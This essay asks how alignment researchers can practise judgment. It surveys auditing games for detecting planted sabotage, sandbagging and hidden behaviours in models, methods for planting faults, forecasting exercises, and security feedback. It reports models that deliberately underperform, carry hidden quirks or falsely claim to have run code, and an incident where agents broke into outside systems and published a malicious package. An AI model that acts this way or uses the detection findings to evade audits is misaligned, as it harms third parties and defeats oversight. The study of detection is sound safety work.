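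Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores, including those the agent had rated as bizarre. Nobody can read 2,100 transcripts in two hours, so much of the human contribution was choosing what to read. Making that choice is a small part of research judgment that a learner could practice.

Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly once in 32 games on average, or once in ten if told that three were saboteurs, which makes Bowman's perfect score a little less impressive. Bowman's stated probabilities are more informative. They put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

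The Brier score, which the forecasting tournaments used, rewards this kind of detail. A correct 97% forecast scores 0.0018, which is nearly perfect. If Bowman had given a benign model a 45% chance of being a saboteur, that forecast would have scored 0.405, not much better than the 0.5 for a coin toss. The two forecasts would be equally good in a right-or-wrong count. Some doubt was reasonable, since one of the benign models had given a clearly false report in a test. A learner who played many such games could also check whether nine in ten of the models she called 90% likely to be faulty really were.

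The exercise had only one auditor, so it can't show how much of the result depended on Bowman. A newcomer with the same transcripts might have read the wrong ones, and another experienced auditor might have wrongly flagged a benign model. Repeating the exercise with the same models wouldn't show whether practice helps, because Bowman now knows the answers.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025) describes a game in which the blue team mostly failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

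### Fifty-six models and fourteen faults

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses software auditors because human auditors are scarce and can play each auditing game only once. The team planted 14 behaviors in four models each, for a total of 56 models. One behavior is to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. Another is to become drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The models rarely disclose these behaviors when asked.

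The investigator was an AI agent that chatted with each model and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows a few of the results.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an automated auditor's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
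| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus the best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. With chat alone, it identified the models that put animal welfare first in 60 of 64 runs, but with the automated auditor's transcripts it did so in only 37. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The "honesty" tool led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In other runs, the summaries described a model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the investigator misread it as flattery.

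Students often make these mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easy compared with thinking of the right one. An auditing game could give learners practice at thinking of hypotheses. Contest players often skip that step because the puzzle's category already suggests what to look for.

AuditBench would need some changes before people could train on it, though. Sheshadri and colleagues published the list of 14 behaviors, so someone who had read it and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without looking at a model, more often than the best tool does. A human player should therefore get one guess, or divide 100% probability among several. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted fault, so players never have to conclude that a model is fine, as Bowman had to for two of the five.

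The answer key isn't perfect, either. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their models already had, so a player could report a real fault and lose the point because nobody had planted it. A learner may also lose the point by reasonably finding nothing wrong with a model whose planted behavior hardly shows. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the smaller models released with AuditBench by how clearly they showed their intended behavior, and used seven in their tests.

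### Recognizing how somebody planted the fault

Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behavior. They trained some models on documents describing the behavior and others on conversations demonstrating it. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations. The two groups also differed in how they were trained not to confess, so the planting method doesn't account for the whole gap.

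The best tool succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned a behavior from documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on models that had learned the same behaviors another way. The tool has a model continue plain text, and documents are plain text, so it probably works well on the first group partly because it resembles their training.

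A person could pick up the same kind of shortcut. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false beliefs in models and found that an auditor could often discover them by asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs. This question worked because of quirks in the training documents, and they advised designers to make sure such documents don't call the planted facts surprising. A learner who found the question would win game after game and reasonably feel that she was getting better. But a model that had picked up a false belief in the ordinary way would have no reason to consider it surprising.

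Planted faults can also leave traces inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow extra training, as they read the first few words of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at naming the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as good at naming the details. Minder and colleagues warned that models trained this narrowly may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

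Other traces show up in ordinary conversation. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models each of 175 questions 20 times and had another model group the answers into positions so incompatible that no speaker could sincerely hold two of them. When asked "Who are you? Describe yourself", GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was. Players might learn to spot this confusion quickly, but a model consistently pursuing a bad goal might not be confused.

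Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behavior can also damage a model's other abilities. Two models with the same planted false beliefs about cakes each showed them about 71% of the time, but one also got stuck repeating itself in everyday chat. In an exercise, such damage can make the planted fault harder or easier to find. Among models with harmless quirks, one tool for reading a model's internal activity revealed more about the less damaged ones. But among models with a planted bias about patients' gender, a similar tool revealed less about those that had kept more of their ability to chat.

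Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of the planting method most directly. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The tools still varied widely in how well they revealed the same quirk, and the planting method that made one quirk easiest to find often didn't do the same for another. Blending the quirk into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault arises, often made it harder to find. A remedy that had removed most of the traces for Minder and colleagues didn't work reliably here.

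Learners might come to recognize how a fault was planted instead of the fault itself. The exercise would then be a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, however fast and clear its feedback was. A course could reduce this danger by planting each fault in several ways and by giving the harmless models extra training, as Anthropic did with its two benign versions. Signs of tampering would then not reveal the answer. The course could also use one planting method only in the final test. If learners did much worse on those models than on the rest, they had probably learned to recognize the earlier planting methods instead of the faults.

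### Faults nobody planted

Real faults have been harder to catch. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems while attempting capture-the-flag challenges. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and too ready to interpret the evidence in ways that let them continue.

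Anthropic's auditor had identified three planted saboteurs in two hours, but the company's pre-release auditing missed the seriousness of a fault that had arisen by itself. Anthropic wrote that the auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real. It has since added one to its tests.

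The comparison is rough because the faults were so different. The saboteurs misbehaved during ordinary coding work, while the recklessness seems to require unusual circumstances. This difference is also a reason to doubt that success in the game carries over to the job. Bowman knew that some of the models might be saboteurs and what they would be trying to do. The people who audited the other models had to think of the danger themselves. A planted fault can't fully test that ability, because whoever plants it has already thought of the danger.

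Natural faults that researchers already know about could make good exercises. Kane and colleagues used two in their tests. A model called Gemma expresses what looks like emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation. A version of another model, Qwen, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Other researchers discovered this only through a large automated search for prompts that trigger it. A learner could try to find either fault, and because nobody planted them, could not succeed just by noticing signs of planting.

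However, the answer key would be incomplete. The search of Qwen found no prompts that made it lash out at users, but such prompts may still exist. A player who reported angry outbursts and had a transcript would have to be awarded the point. If she had no transcript, nobody could be sure she was wrong.

### Do players get better?

All these games were designed to test tools and procedures, and nobody seems to have published one that measured whether players improve with repetition. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (2026) comes close in format. A red team trained pairs of similar models, one of them with a hidden harmful behavior, and a blue team tried over several rounds to identify that model. One method picked the right model every time when the red team gave hints. But the rounds changed from image classifiers to language models, and many of the earlier methods were no use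 on language models, so comparing early and late rounds wouldn't show whether the blue team had become more skilled.

An exercise that measured improvement would need a steady supply of new models, since a player can't reuse a model after learning its answer. AuditBench makes this more practical because it includes a way to make more models in addition to its 56. FAR.AI, a research organization that worked with the AI Security Institute, has also released an app that lets anyone try to detect underperforming models.

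People who study the insides of neural networks already have practice puzzles. Alejandro Acelas designed three as a "training ground", because many other ways of learning the subject give people no feedback on whether they have really discovered anything. In each, the player studies a small network that has learned a simple rule. A website automatically scores the player's solution by how well it matches examples the player hasn't seen. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* collects similar problems that accompany the course material of ARENA, a training program for alignment engineers. Those problems inspired Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that was due to resume in September 2026 after a summer break.

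In one of Bau Lab's puzzles, the player has to work out how a network counts the different symbols in a list of ten. The network might check for each possible symbol in turn and add up the results, or it might go through the list and count each symbol only the first time it appears. The player can test a theory by predicting what a change to the network or its input will do, and finds out immediately whether the prediction was right. Few other alignment exercises let a learner check a prediction so quickly.

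Jane Street, a trading firm, published a harder puzzle that gave players every number in the network. The network output 0 for almost every input, so players would have learned little from trying random inputs and had to examine the network itself. The firm says its researchers sometimes face a similar task when interpreting complex models.

Players probably get better at solving these puzzles, and may well get better at reading small networks. Whether the skill transfers to large models is much less certain. A player knows from the start the one thing the network does, such as counting symbols, but an auditor has to decide which of a large model's thousands of behaviors to examine closely.

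## Can research judgment be measured?

Testing whether an exercise improves research judgment requires measuring people's judgment before and after it. Judgment is hard to measure and slow to learn because it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was good. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors new researchers, uses "research taste" for the intuitions that guide every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding which odd result to pursue. He thinks talent matters but taste is mostly learned from examples, much as a neural network learns, and that researchers get too few of them. They may find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but wait months or years to find out whether a project was worth doing. He therefore expects people to get better at designing experiments much sooner than at choosing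 projects.

Chris Olah, who works in the same field, estimated that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. His *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) suggests ways to get more. In one exercise, a researcher lists ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ideas they disagree about. In another, the researcher watches for other people trying ideas she has already had and compares the results with what she expected. Olah thought such exercises had helped him and a few people he mentored, but he called himself "hardly an expert".

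A mentor's rating takes minutes and a project takes months, so researchers can collect far more ratings than project results, but the ratings are less reliable. Christian Szegedy, another researcher, told Olah that most of his mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now.

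### How often do safety researchers agree?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers separately scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

In *TASTE*, one researcher's preference matched another's about 53% of the time before the discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. A reply to a reader's question confirmed that agreement beat chance only after the discussion. It rose to 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each preference with those of the other pair, so partners persuading each other can't fully explain the rise. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone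 had misread a proposal.

The final test included only the 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement was 77%, and the best AI model agreed with the researchers on 60%. A trainee could take the same test, but it leaves out comparisons with closer scores and, like the ShadowBox exercise for Marines, measures only agreement with experts.

### Forty hours on one chip

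Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured research judgment by results instead of opinions. They built eight open-ended AI research tasks and had people and AI models decide which experiments to run. The same separate AI agent wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results for everyone, so poor programming skills didn't put anyone with good ideas at a disadvantage.

The real tasks are secret, but a sample task shows the kind of decision involved. The researcher chooses text from a pool of unfiltered web pages to train a small language model in nine languages. All the languages count equally towards the score, but the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu pages more than four times. The researcher must decide whether the repetition is worthwhile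 and which pages are too poor to use.

Each attempt allowed 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. To compare a model with an expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of their two final scores and ask how long each needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes lower, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. They combine the results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. They compare the newest models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units.

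Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, measured against the best expert attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed so much between tasks. Its lead in the quality of final results was smaller, with an improvement over a deliberately naive solution that was 1.14 times the best expert's.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in their performance but don't give a figure. With only 24 human attempts, an average of three per task, they can't tell how much of the variance was skill and how much was luck. This matters a great deal for testing a course, though not much for ranking AI models, which made six attempts at each task. To show that a trainee improved, a tester needs to know how much the same person's score varies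 when nothing has changed.

Repeating the test would also be expensive. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, so testing 20 trainees and 20 other people before and after a course would cost about $730,000. Both groups would probably do better the second time because they knew the setup. The experts often had experiments rejected for incomplete descriptions, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten.

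Judging from the records, a course could teach trainees to measure how much a result varies when they repeat the same experiment. The strongest experts did this first, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment at all. A teacher could check whether trainees pick up the experts' habit without paying for 40 hours of computing for each trainee.

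### Which idea will work better?

A test that takes less work to run asks people to predict the results of experiments that others have already run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The better idea was the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers who study how computers process language and assigned five to each topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair.

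The majority view of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, the experts could be somewhat better or worse than chance. Taking only the best person on each topic raises the figure to 60%, but this is weak evidence of skill because Wen and colleagues chose the best people after seeing the scores. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would typically get about 69%.

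An AI system trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% on the same questions and 77% on the full set of 1,585. Before training, the model did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that even small models trained on past results could match or beat the leading general ones. The descriptions therefore seem to contain cues that predict the answer, which is the first thing Kahneman and Klein would look for. People may not be able to learn all of these cues, since 6,000 pairs are too many to study in an afternoon. But Wen and colleagues also found that the experts often chose an idea with complicated mathematics when the simpler idea was better, and a person could learn to watch for that.

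Experience doesn't necessarily teach people such cues. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had 15 practitioners predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors different versions of a web page and measures which does better. All of them had run such tests for at least two years, so they had presumably seen many results. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they felt highly confident. A majority vote predicted 24 of the 50 results correctly. The practitioners often made the same mistakes because they shared the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. Safety researchers who agree about a proposal could also be making a shared mistake, and more discussion might not reveal it.

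### Predict first, then run the experiment

These studies suggest a simple exercise. The learner reads the plan for an experiment, predicts the result and records a probability. Then she runs the experiment, or looks up the result if somebody else has run it, and scores her forecast.

Some alignment questions already fit this format. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from training data whether a model will misbehave, before anyone trains it. This is difficult because data that look harmless, or bad in only one narrow way, can lead to much broader misbehavior. Leading AI models weren't good at these forecasts by default, but a method that divided the problem into parts did better than chance.

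Suppose a learner reads a set of examples of insecure code and gives a 70% chance that a model trained on them will also give harmful medical advice. If it does, her Brier score, the measure used in the forecasting tournaments, is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it doesn't, her score is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Lower is better, so she might be tempted to exaggerate when she feels fairly sure. If she believes the probability is p but writes down q, the score she should expect is:

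expected score = 2 × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

This is lowest when q equals p. If she believes 70%, she should expect 0.42 if she writes 70% and 0.50 if she writes 90% to sound decisive.

The score also rewards telling good ideas from bad ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether the same ten ideas will work, and four do. Ana knows that about 40% of such ideas work, so she gives each one a 40% chance. Ben gives four ideas an 80% chance and the other six a 20% chance. One of the four fails, and one of the six works.

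| Forecast | Ideas that worked | Ideas that failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 40% for all ten | 4 × 0.72 | 6 × 0.32 | 4.80 |
| Ben, 80% for four | 3 × 0.08 | 1 × 1.28 | 1.52 |
| Ben, 20% for six | 1 × 1.28 | 5 × 0.08 | 1.68 |

Ana averages 0.48 and Ben averages 0.32. Ana's probabilities are perfectly accurate as a group, but they don't help her decide which idea to try first. If each had time to test only four ideas, Ben would find three that worked, and Ana would find one or two on average.

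Learners shouldn't choose which experiments to forecast, because anyone can get an excellent score by predicting that silly ideas will fail. Even with a fair selection, forecasting results is a different skill from choosing which experiments to run. The easiest experiments to forecast are often the least useful to run, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict a result accurately can save the computing time for something less certain. Instructors could score the forecasts and separately ask learners which experiment they would run next.

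Some results vary too much for anyone to predict exactly. Jaffe and Sherburn also had AI models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. To find out how much of the error was unavoidable, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each and measured how much the scores varied. This variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. Models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last one. An exercise needs a similar check, or learners will look for lessons in random differences.

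Measuring judgment also takes a lot of experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) uses 288 ideas with measured results. It asks models to predict each idea's score rather than pick the better of two, because a pick doesn't show how big the forecaster thinks the difference is. People could practice on a similar collection and check each answer immediately.

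### Arnold's physics puzzles

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, wanted to train research taste in unfamiliar fields, particularly alignment. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argued that people who want to think better about questions with poor feedback should practice inventing better feedback. He started with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics. He worked on each puzzle until he was 95% sure of his answer, checked it, and considered how he could have solved it better. He graded himself partly on whether he was right, but mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think.

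A learner who aims to be right 95% of the time can check that forecast as well as her answers, but checking it properly takes many puzzles. Someone who is right only 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of making at most one mistake in twenty puzzles, which would look like 95% accuracy or better.

Arnold also sketched a much better test than most courses have had. A large group would spend months solving hard problems from several very different fields, in random order, and record whether they expected each approach to work. If people who got a problem late in the program did better on it than those who got it early, the practice had probably helped. He also wanted a control group.

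Arnold hasn't run that experiment. After about two years, he reported having held six workshops for around four people each. Participants in the first paid $200. They valued it at $800 on average at the time and $1,100 six months later, although some decided it hadn't been valuable. Early answers from later workshops looked less favorable, and all these figures are participants' own opinions. Arnold has since put more weight on whether people use the techniques in their jobs, partly because a particular person couldn't tell from a trial's average whether the practice was worth it for them.

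One reader objected that this kind of practice suits engineering better than a young science, where the hard part is finding the right question. Charles Darwin tested his geology by predicting which rocks he would find, but the reader couldn't see how such practice would have helped him realise sooner that species change. Arnold replied that alignment researchers were already drifting towards questions with easy feedback, and that he wanted to help them make progress on questions without it.

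### What a score can't reach

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a problem and a way of scoring progress, so their test doesn't cover choosing a problem worth solving. It measures the part of taste that *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste, described as "choosing how to climb the mountain". Their tasks also didn't call for much invention, and none of the final submissions, from people or models, contained a component new to the literature. Alignment researchers often have to work without an agreed score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks that could be chance.

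Researchers can score some alignment ideas by testing them. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and tested the resulting methods on existing models. The best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A course could show trainees how a method performed on a small model, ask them for the probability that it would work on a larger one, and then show them the result. That would give them practice at predicting whether a result will hold as models grow, which is one of the hardest judgments in the field.

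But such an exercise can only use a larger model that already exists. If Barak is right that future systems will mostly be scaled-up versions of today's, people who forecast these results well should also be fairly good at judging which schemes will keep working. If much more capable systems fail in new ways, as Demski fears, someone could have an excellent Brier score on every model built so far and still trust a scheme that fails on the next one.

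## The feedback a learner gets in security and in alignment

Practice improves judgment only if learners find out which of their judgments were right. They can check a forecast about an experiment's result by running the experiment, but often they can check an objection to a safety scheme only by getting another person's opinion. The table compares four exercises with vulnerability hunting, the job of looking for flaws in real software that people use. The numbers of cases are rough guesses for a year of regular practice.

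| Practice | Who or what decides | How soon | How often the verdict is wrong | Cases a learner can do | Do real events correct it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag contest | A computer compares the flag with the stored one | Within a second | Almost never | Hundreds | Rarely, because the flaw exists only in the puzzle |
| Vulnerability hunting | The software, then its owner | Minutes to months | Rarely for an attack that works, but nobody knows how many flaws the hunter missed | Fewer, since one flaw can take weeks | Often, through other hunters' discoveries and real intrusions |
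| Builder/breaker round | The other player or a mentor | Minutes | Unknown | Dozens | Seldom, since most schemes are for systems that don't exist yet |
| Auditing game | A record of the planted fault | Hours | Rarely for the planted fault, more often for faults nobody planted | Few, since a player can use each model only once | Only if a similar fault turns up in a model people use |
| Scored research forecast | The result of an experiment | Seconds if someone has already run it, days or more if not | Depends on how much the result varies between runs | Hundreds | Yes, if others repeat the experiment or try it on larger models |

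### A refund of $100

Vulnerability hunters get the fullest feedback. Suppose a hunter wonders whether an online shop would accept a payment of −$100 and send her a refund. If the shop offers a bug bounty that allows such tests, she can try it from her own account and see whether the money arrives. The payment question comes from *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment* (elspood, 2022), a post whose author has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000.

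She then reports the flaw, and the shop's staff decide what it is worth. They may tell her that an accountant checks every refund and would have stopped this one, so the flaw matters less than she thought. When they fix it, she can try to get around the fix. If they publish the flaw, other hunters can check her report and look for the same mistake in other shops. If a thief found it first, the shop's losses show how serious it was.

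These verdicts partly check each other because they come from people with different interests. The shop wants to pay a small bounty and the hunter wants a large one, but a thief's success doesn't depend on either's opinion.

Nobody can tell her about a flaw that everyone has missed, though. If she spends a week on the shop and finds nothing, the shop may be secure, or it may have a flaw that someone will exploit next year. Real intrusions don't reliably reveal such flaws, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed, like the team that planted the trap door in Multics. So hunters learn much more about their false alarms, which they soon discover when an attack fails, than about their misses.

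Even false alarms can last a long time if people only talk about them. lc (2023) warned in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* that it is easy to write a story about an attack that an ordinary, security-aware programmer will believe. Newcomers are often shocked by how many of their attacks "almost" work but fail over small details because engineers anticipated them. Chess players call imagining threats that aren't there "seeing ghosts". The security slogan "POC || GTFO" is a rude way of saying "proof of concept or get out". A hacker gets no credit for even a good argument until the attack works, at least on a toy program.

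lc illustrates the slogan with an imaginary conversation from the 1980s. A partygoer tells the developer of a network service that somebody could send it a message too long for the memory set aside, and so overwrite the program's code. They agree to make the code impossible to overwrite. Years later attackers bring down much of the internet anyway, because the real attack doesn't work the way either of them imagined. In a second version, the developer demands a proof. The partygoer spends eight weeks on one, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with an attack that works by a different route. Now they can choose a defense against something real, although in lc's story a cleverer attack eventually defeats that one too.

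A builder/breaker round is usually more like the first conversation, because the players can't spend eight weeks making a failure happen in an AI that nobody has built. One reader of lc's post commented that nobody should want a proof of concept of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested a milder rule that people should either provide a proof or admit they are unsure. If programmers often believe convincing but false stories about software they can run, alignment researchers should expect some of their own stories to be false too.

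Later events may not correct the storytellers, either. lc points out that people remember the break-ins that happened and forget the predicted ones that didn't. A critic who lists everything that could go wrong will eventually look prescient, even if most of the list was wrong. Scoring every prediction, including those that didn't come true, would prevent this.

### What a noisy judge costs

When a person decides the answers, some of the verdicts will be wrong. A simple model shows how much practice this wastes. Suppose a learner decides whether each of a series of proposals has a fatal flaw, and a judge marks her answers. She is right with probability a, and the judge is right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they make their mistakes independently:

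agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the learner is right 70% of the time and the judge 60%, they agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases. A weaker learner who is right 60% of the time agrees with the same judge on 52%. A ten-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a two-point difference in how often the judge marks the learner right.

To tell such small gaps from luck takes a great many cases. If r₁ and r₂ are the two learners' rates of agreement with the judge, the number each must do is roughly:

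n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good learners.

| How often the judge is right | Marks of the 70% learner | Marks of the 60% learner | Cases each must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 60% | 350 |
| 90% | 66% | 58% | 570 |
| 80% | 62% | 56% | 1,050 |
| 70% | 58% | 54% | 2,400 |
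| 60% | 54% | 52% | 9,800 |

The researchers who compared pairs of published ideas spent about nine minutes on each pair. At that speed, 350 cases would take about 53 hours, which could fit into a course. The 9,800 cases needed with the worst judge in the table would take 1,470 hours, or most of a working year.

A judge who is right only 60% of the time may be realistic. Before discussion, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed about 53% of the time, which is how often two independent judges would agree if each were right 62% of the time. After discussion, they agreed on an estimated 77% of the clearer comparisons, which would fit judges who are right about 87% of the time. Their actual accuracy might be lower, because people also agree when they share a mistake.

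Sharing the judge's mistakes does more harm than random noise. A learner who has studied the 60% judge so closely that she always predicts his answer gets full marks, though she is right only 60% of the time. The independent learner, who is right 70% of the time, still gets 54%. The less accurate learner therefore ranks higher, and giving them more cases would only make everyone more confident in the wrong ranking.

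Adding judges has a limited benefit. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and each learner must still work through about 4,400 cases. The three judges would also have to make more judgments in total than the single judge did. A course designer would do much better to find 350 cases with known answers.

This applies only to marks. A counterexample that a learner can check herself may teach her something on the first day, even if the mentor who found it is a poor judge of which proposals will succeed.

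### The same flaw every year

Accurate verdicts don't guarantee that people draw the right lesson from them. elspood tested one organization's security annually and reported the same flaw each time. The organization's website displayed text from visitors to other visitors, so an attacker could enter code that the other visitors' browsers would run. Each year the programmers blocked the pattern in elspood's latest attack, and at the next test elspood found one they hadn't blocked. The lasting solution was to encode the text so that browsers would display it instead of running it.

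The programmers had excellent feedback by the standards of alignment research. Every year an expert showed them, with a working attack, that their last repair had failed. But each attack concerned one pattern, so they learned only about individual patterns. elspood says the whole software industry needed many examples of this kind of flaw before people understood what a correct solution looked like.

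In 2022, elspood thought alignment researchers would probably have to imagine examples of each kind of failure rather than collect several real ones, because the first real one "has a high chance of killing us". Since nobody can tell in advance which example will reveal the general solution, elspood recommended continuing to invent and record them long after it seemed pointless. This supports playing many builder/breaker rounds, but only if players look for what the failures have in common. Otherwise they may end up like the programmers, with a long list of patterns to block.

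elspood also had some experience of training people. For every feature that developers planned, elspood asked them to write at least three "abuser stories" about how somebody could misuse it. The habit was hard to instill in most engineers, and elspood relied on developing one or two security "champions" in each team. This is one professional's recollection, but it fits Schneier's suspicion that aptitude matters. It also fits a simpler explanation. The best predictor of how many security defects an organization had, in elspood's experience, was how strongly its leaders supported fixing them. One employer threatened to fire developers who marked a security defect as closed without repairing it. Some engineers may have been able to think of abuser stories but had little reason to bother.

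The one kind of verdict in security that can deal with missed flaws is a mathematical proof that a program has no flaws of a certain type. elspood's post was pessimistic about such proofs, but in a discussion of its section *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood accepted that software could have proofs of many, or even all, of the security properties people want. However, a proof requires an exact statement of what to prove. A programmer can state that a program never writes outside its own memory, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI to have good goals.

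### Does a training process think back?

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputed that intuitions from security carry over to alignment at all. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. But if a training technique gives an AI good values 99% of the time, nothing in the training process will study the technique and find a way around it. One failure in a hundred might still be too many, depending on what that AI could do, but the rate wouldn't keep getting worse.

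Pope also thought machine learning was too strange for borrowed intuitions to be reliable. An engineer can swap two neighboring layers of a large network and lose little performance, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. People who specialize in why things fail have been badly wrong about machine learning before. Learning theorists used to expect very large networks to memorize their training examples and fail on new ones, but the networks worked. If those theorists had judged a builder/breaker round about deep learning, the breakers would have won, and the players would have believed the wrong lesson until somebody trained the networks.

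If Pope is right, learners in alignment have the advantage that what they learn about training should stay true for longer than what defenders learn about hackers. *Validating Computer Security Methods* (Roque, 2017) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that a physicist can take his time over an experiment because "he need not fear that nature will in time discover his tricks". However, alignment researchers would have no adversary to find their mistakes, as hackers do for defenders.

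Roque asks whether an opponent could deliberately make a method stop working. His example is a botanist studying plants in a wildlife park. She can stay safe from floods by keeping near high ground, since floods don't adapt to her precautions. She can also keep near her truck to stay safe from tigers, but a tiger may learn to creep in between her and the truck. In these terms, Pope thinks a training process is like a flood, while his critics worry that it could produce a tiger.

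One reader argued that people build artificial intelligence so that it will think, so anyone proposing an alignment method should ask what happens if the AI thinks about that method. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent and that security thinking would then be appropriate, but he was talking about how to avoid creating one. The reader agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone, but thought that most combinations of data and goals would produce a misaligned AI, so researchers needed a security mindset to choose the right combination. Coral had made a similar argument in MIRI's 2017 dialogue, saying that the attacker's search matters more than the hostility.

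By the end, the two mainly disagreed about how often training goes wrong, which experiments can provide evidence on. If training rarely goes wrong, learners should spend most of their time forecasting and running experiments. If it often does, they also need practice against an opponent that adapts to them, such as an auditing game in which the red team sees how the blue team found the last fault and changes its methods.

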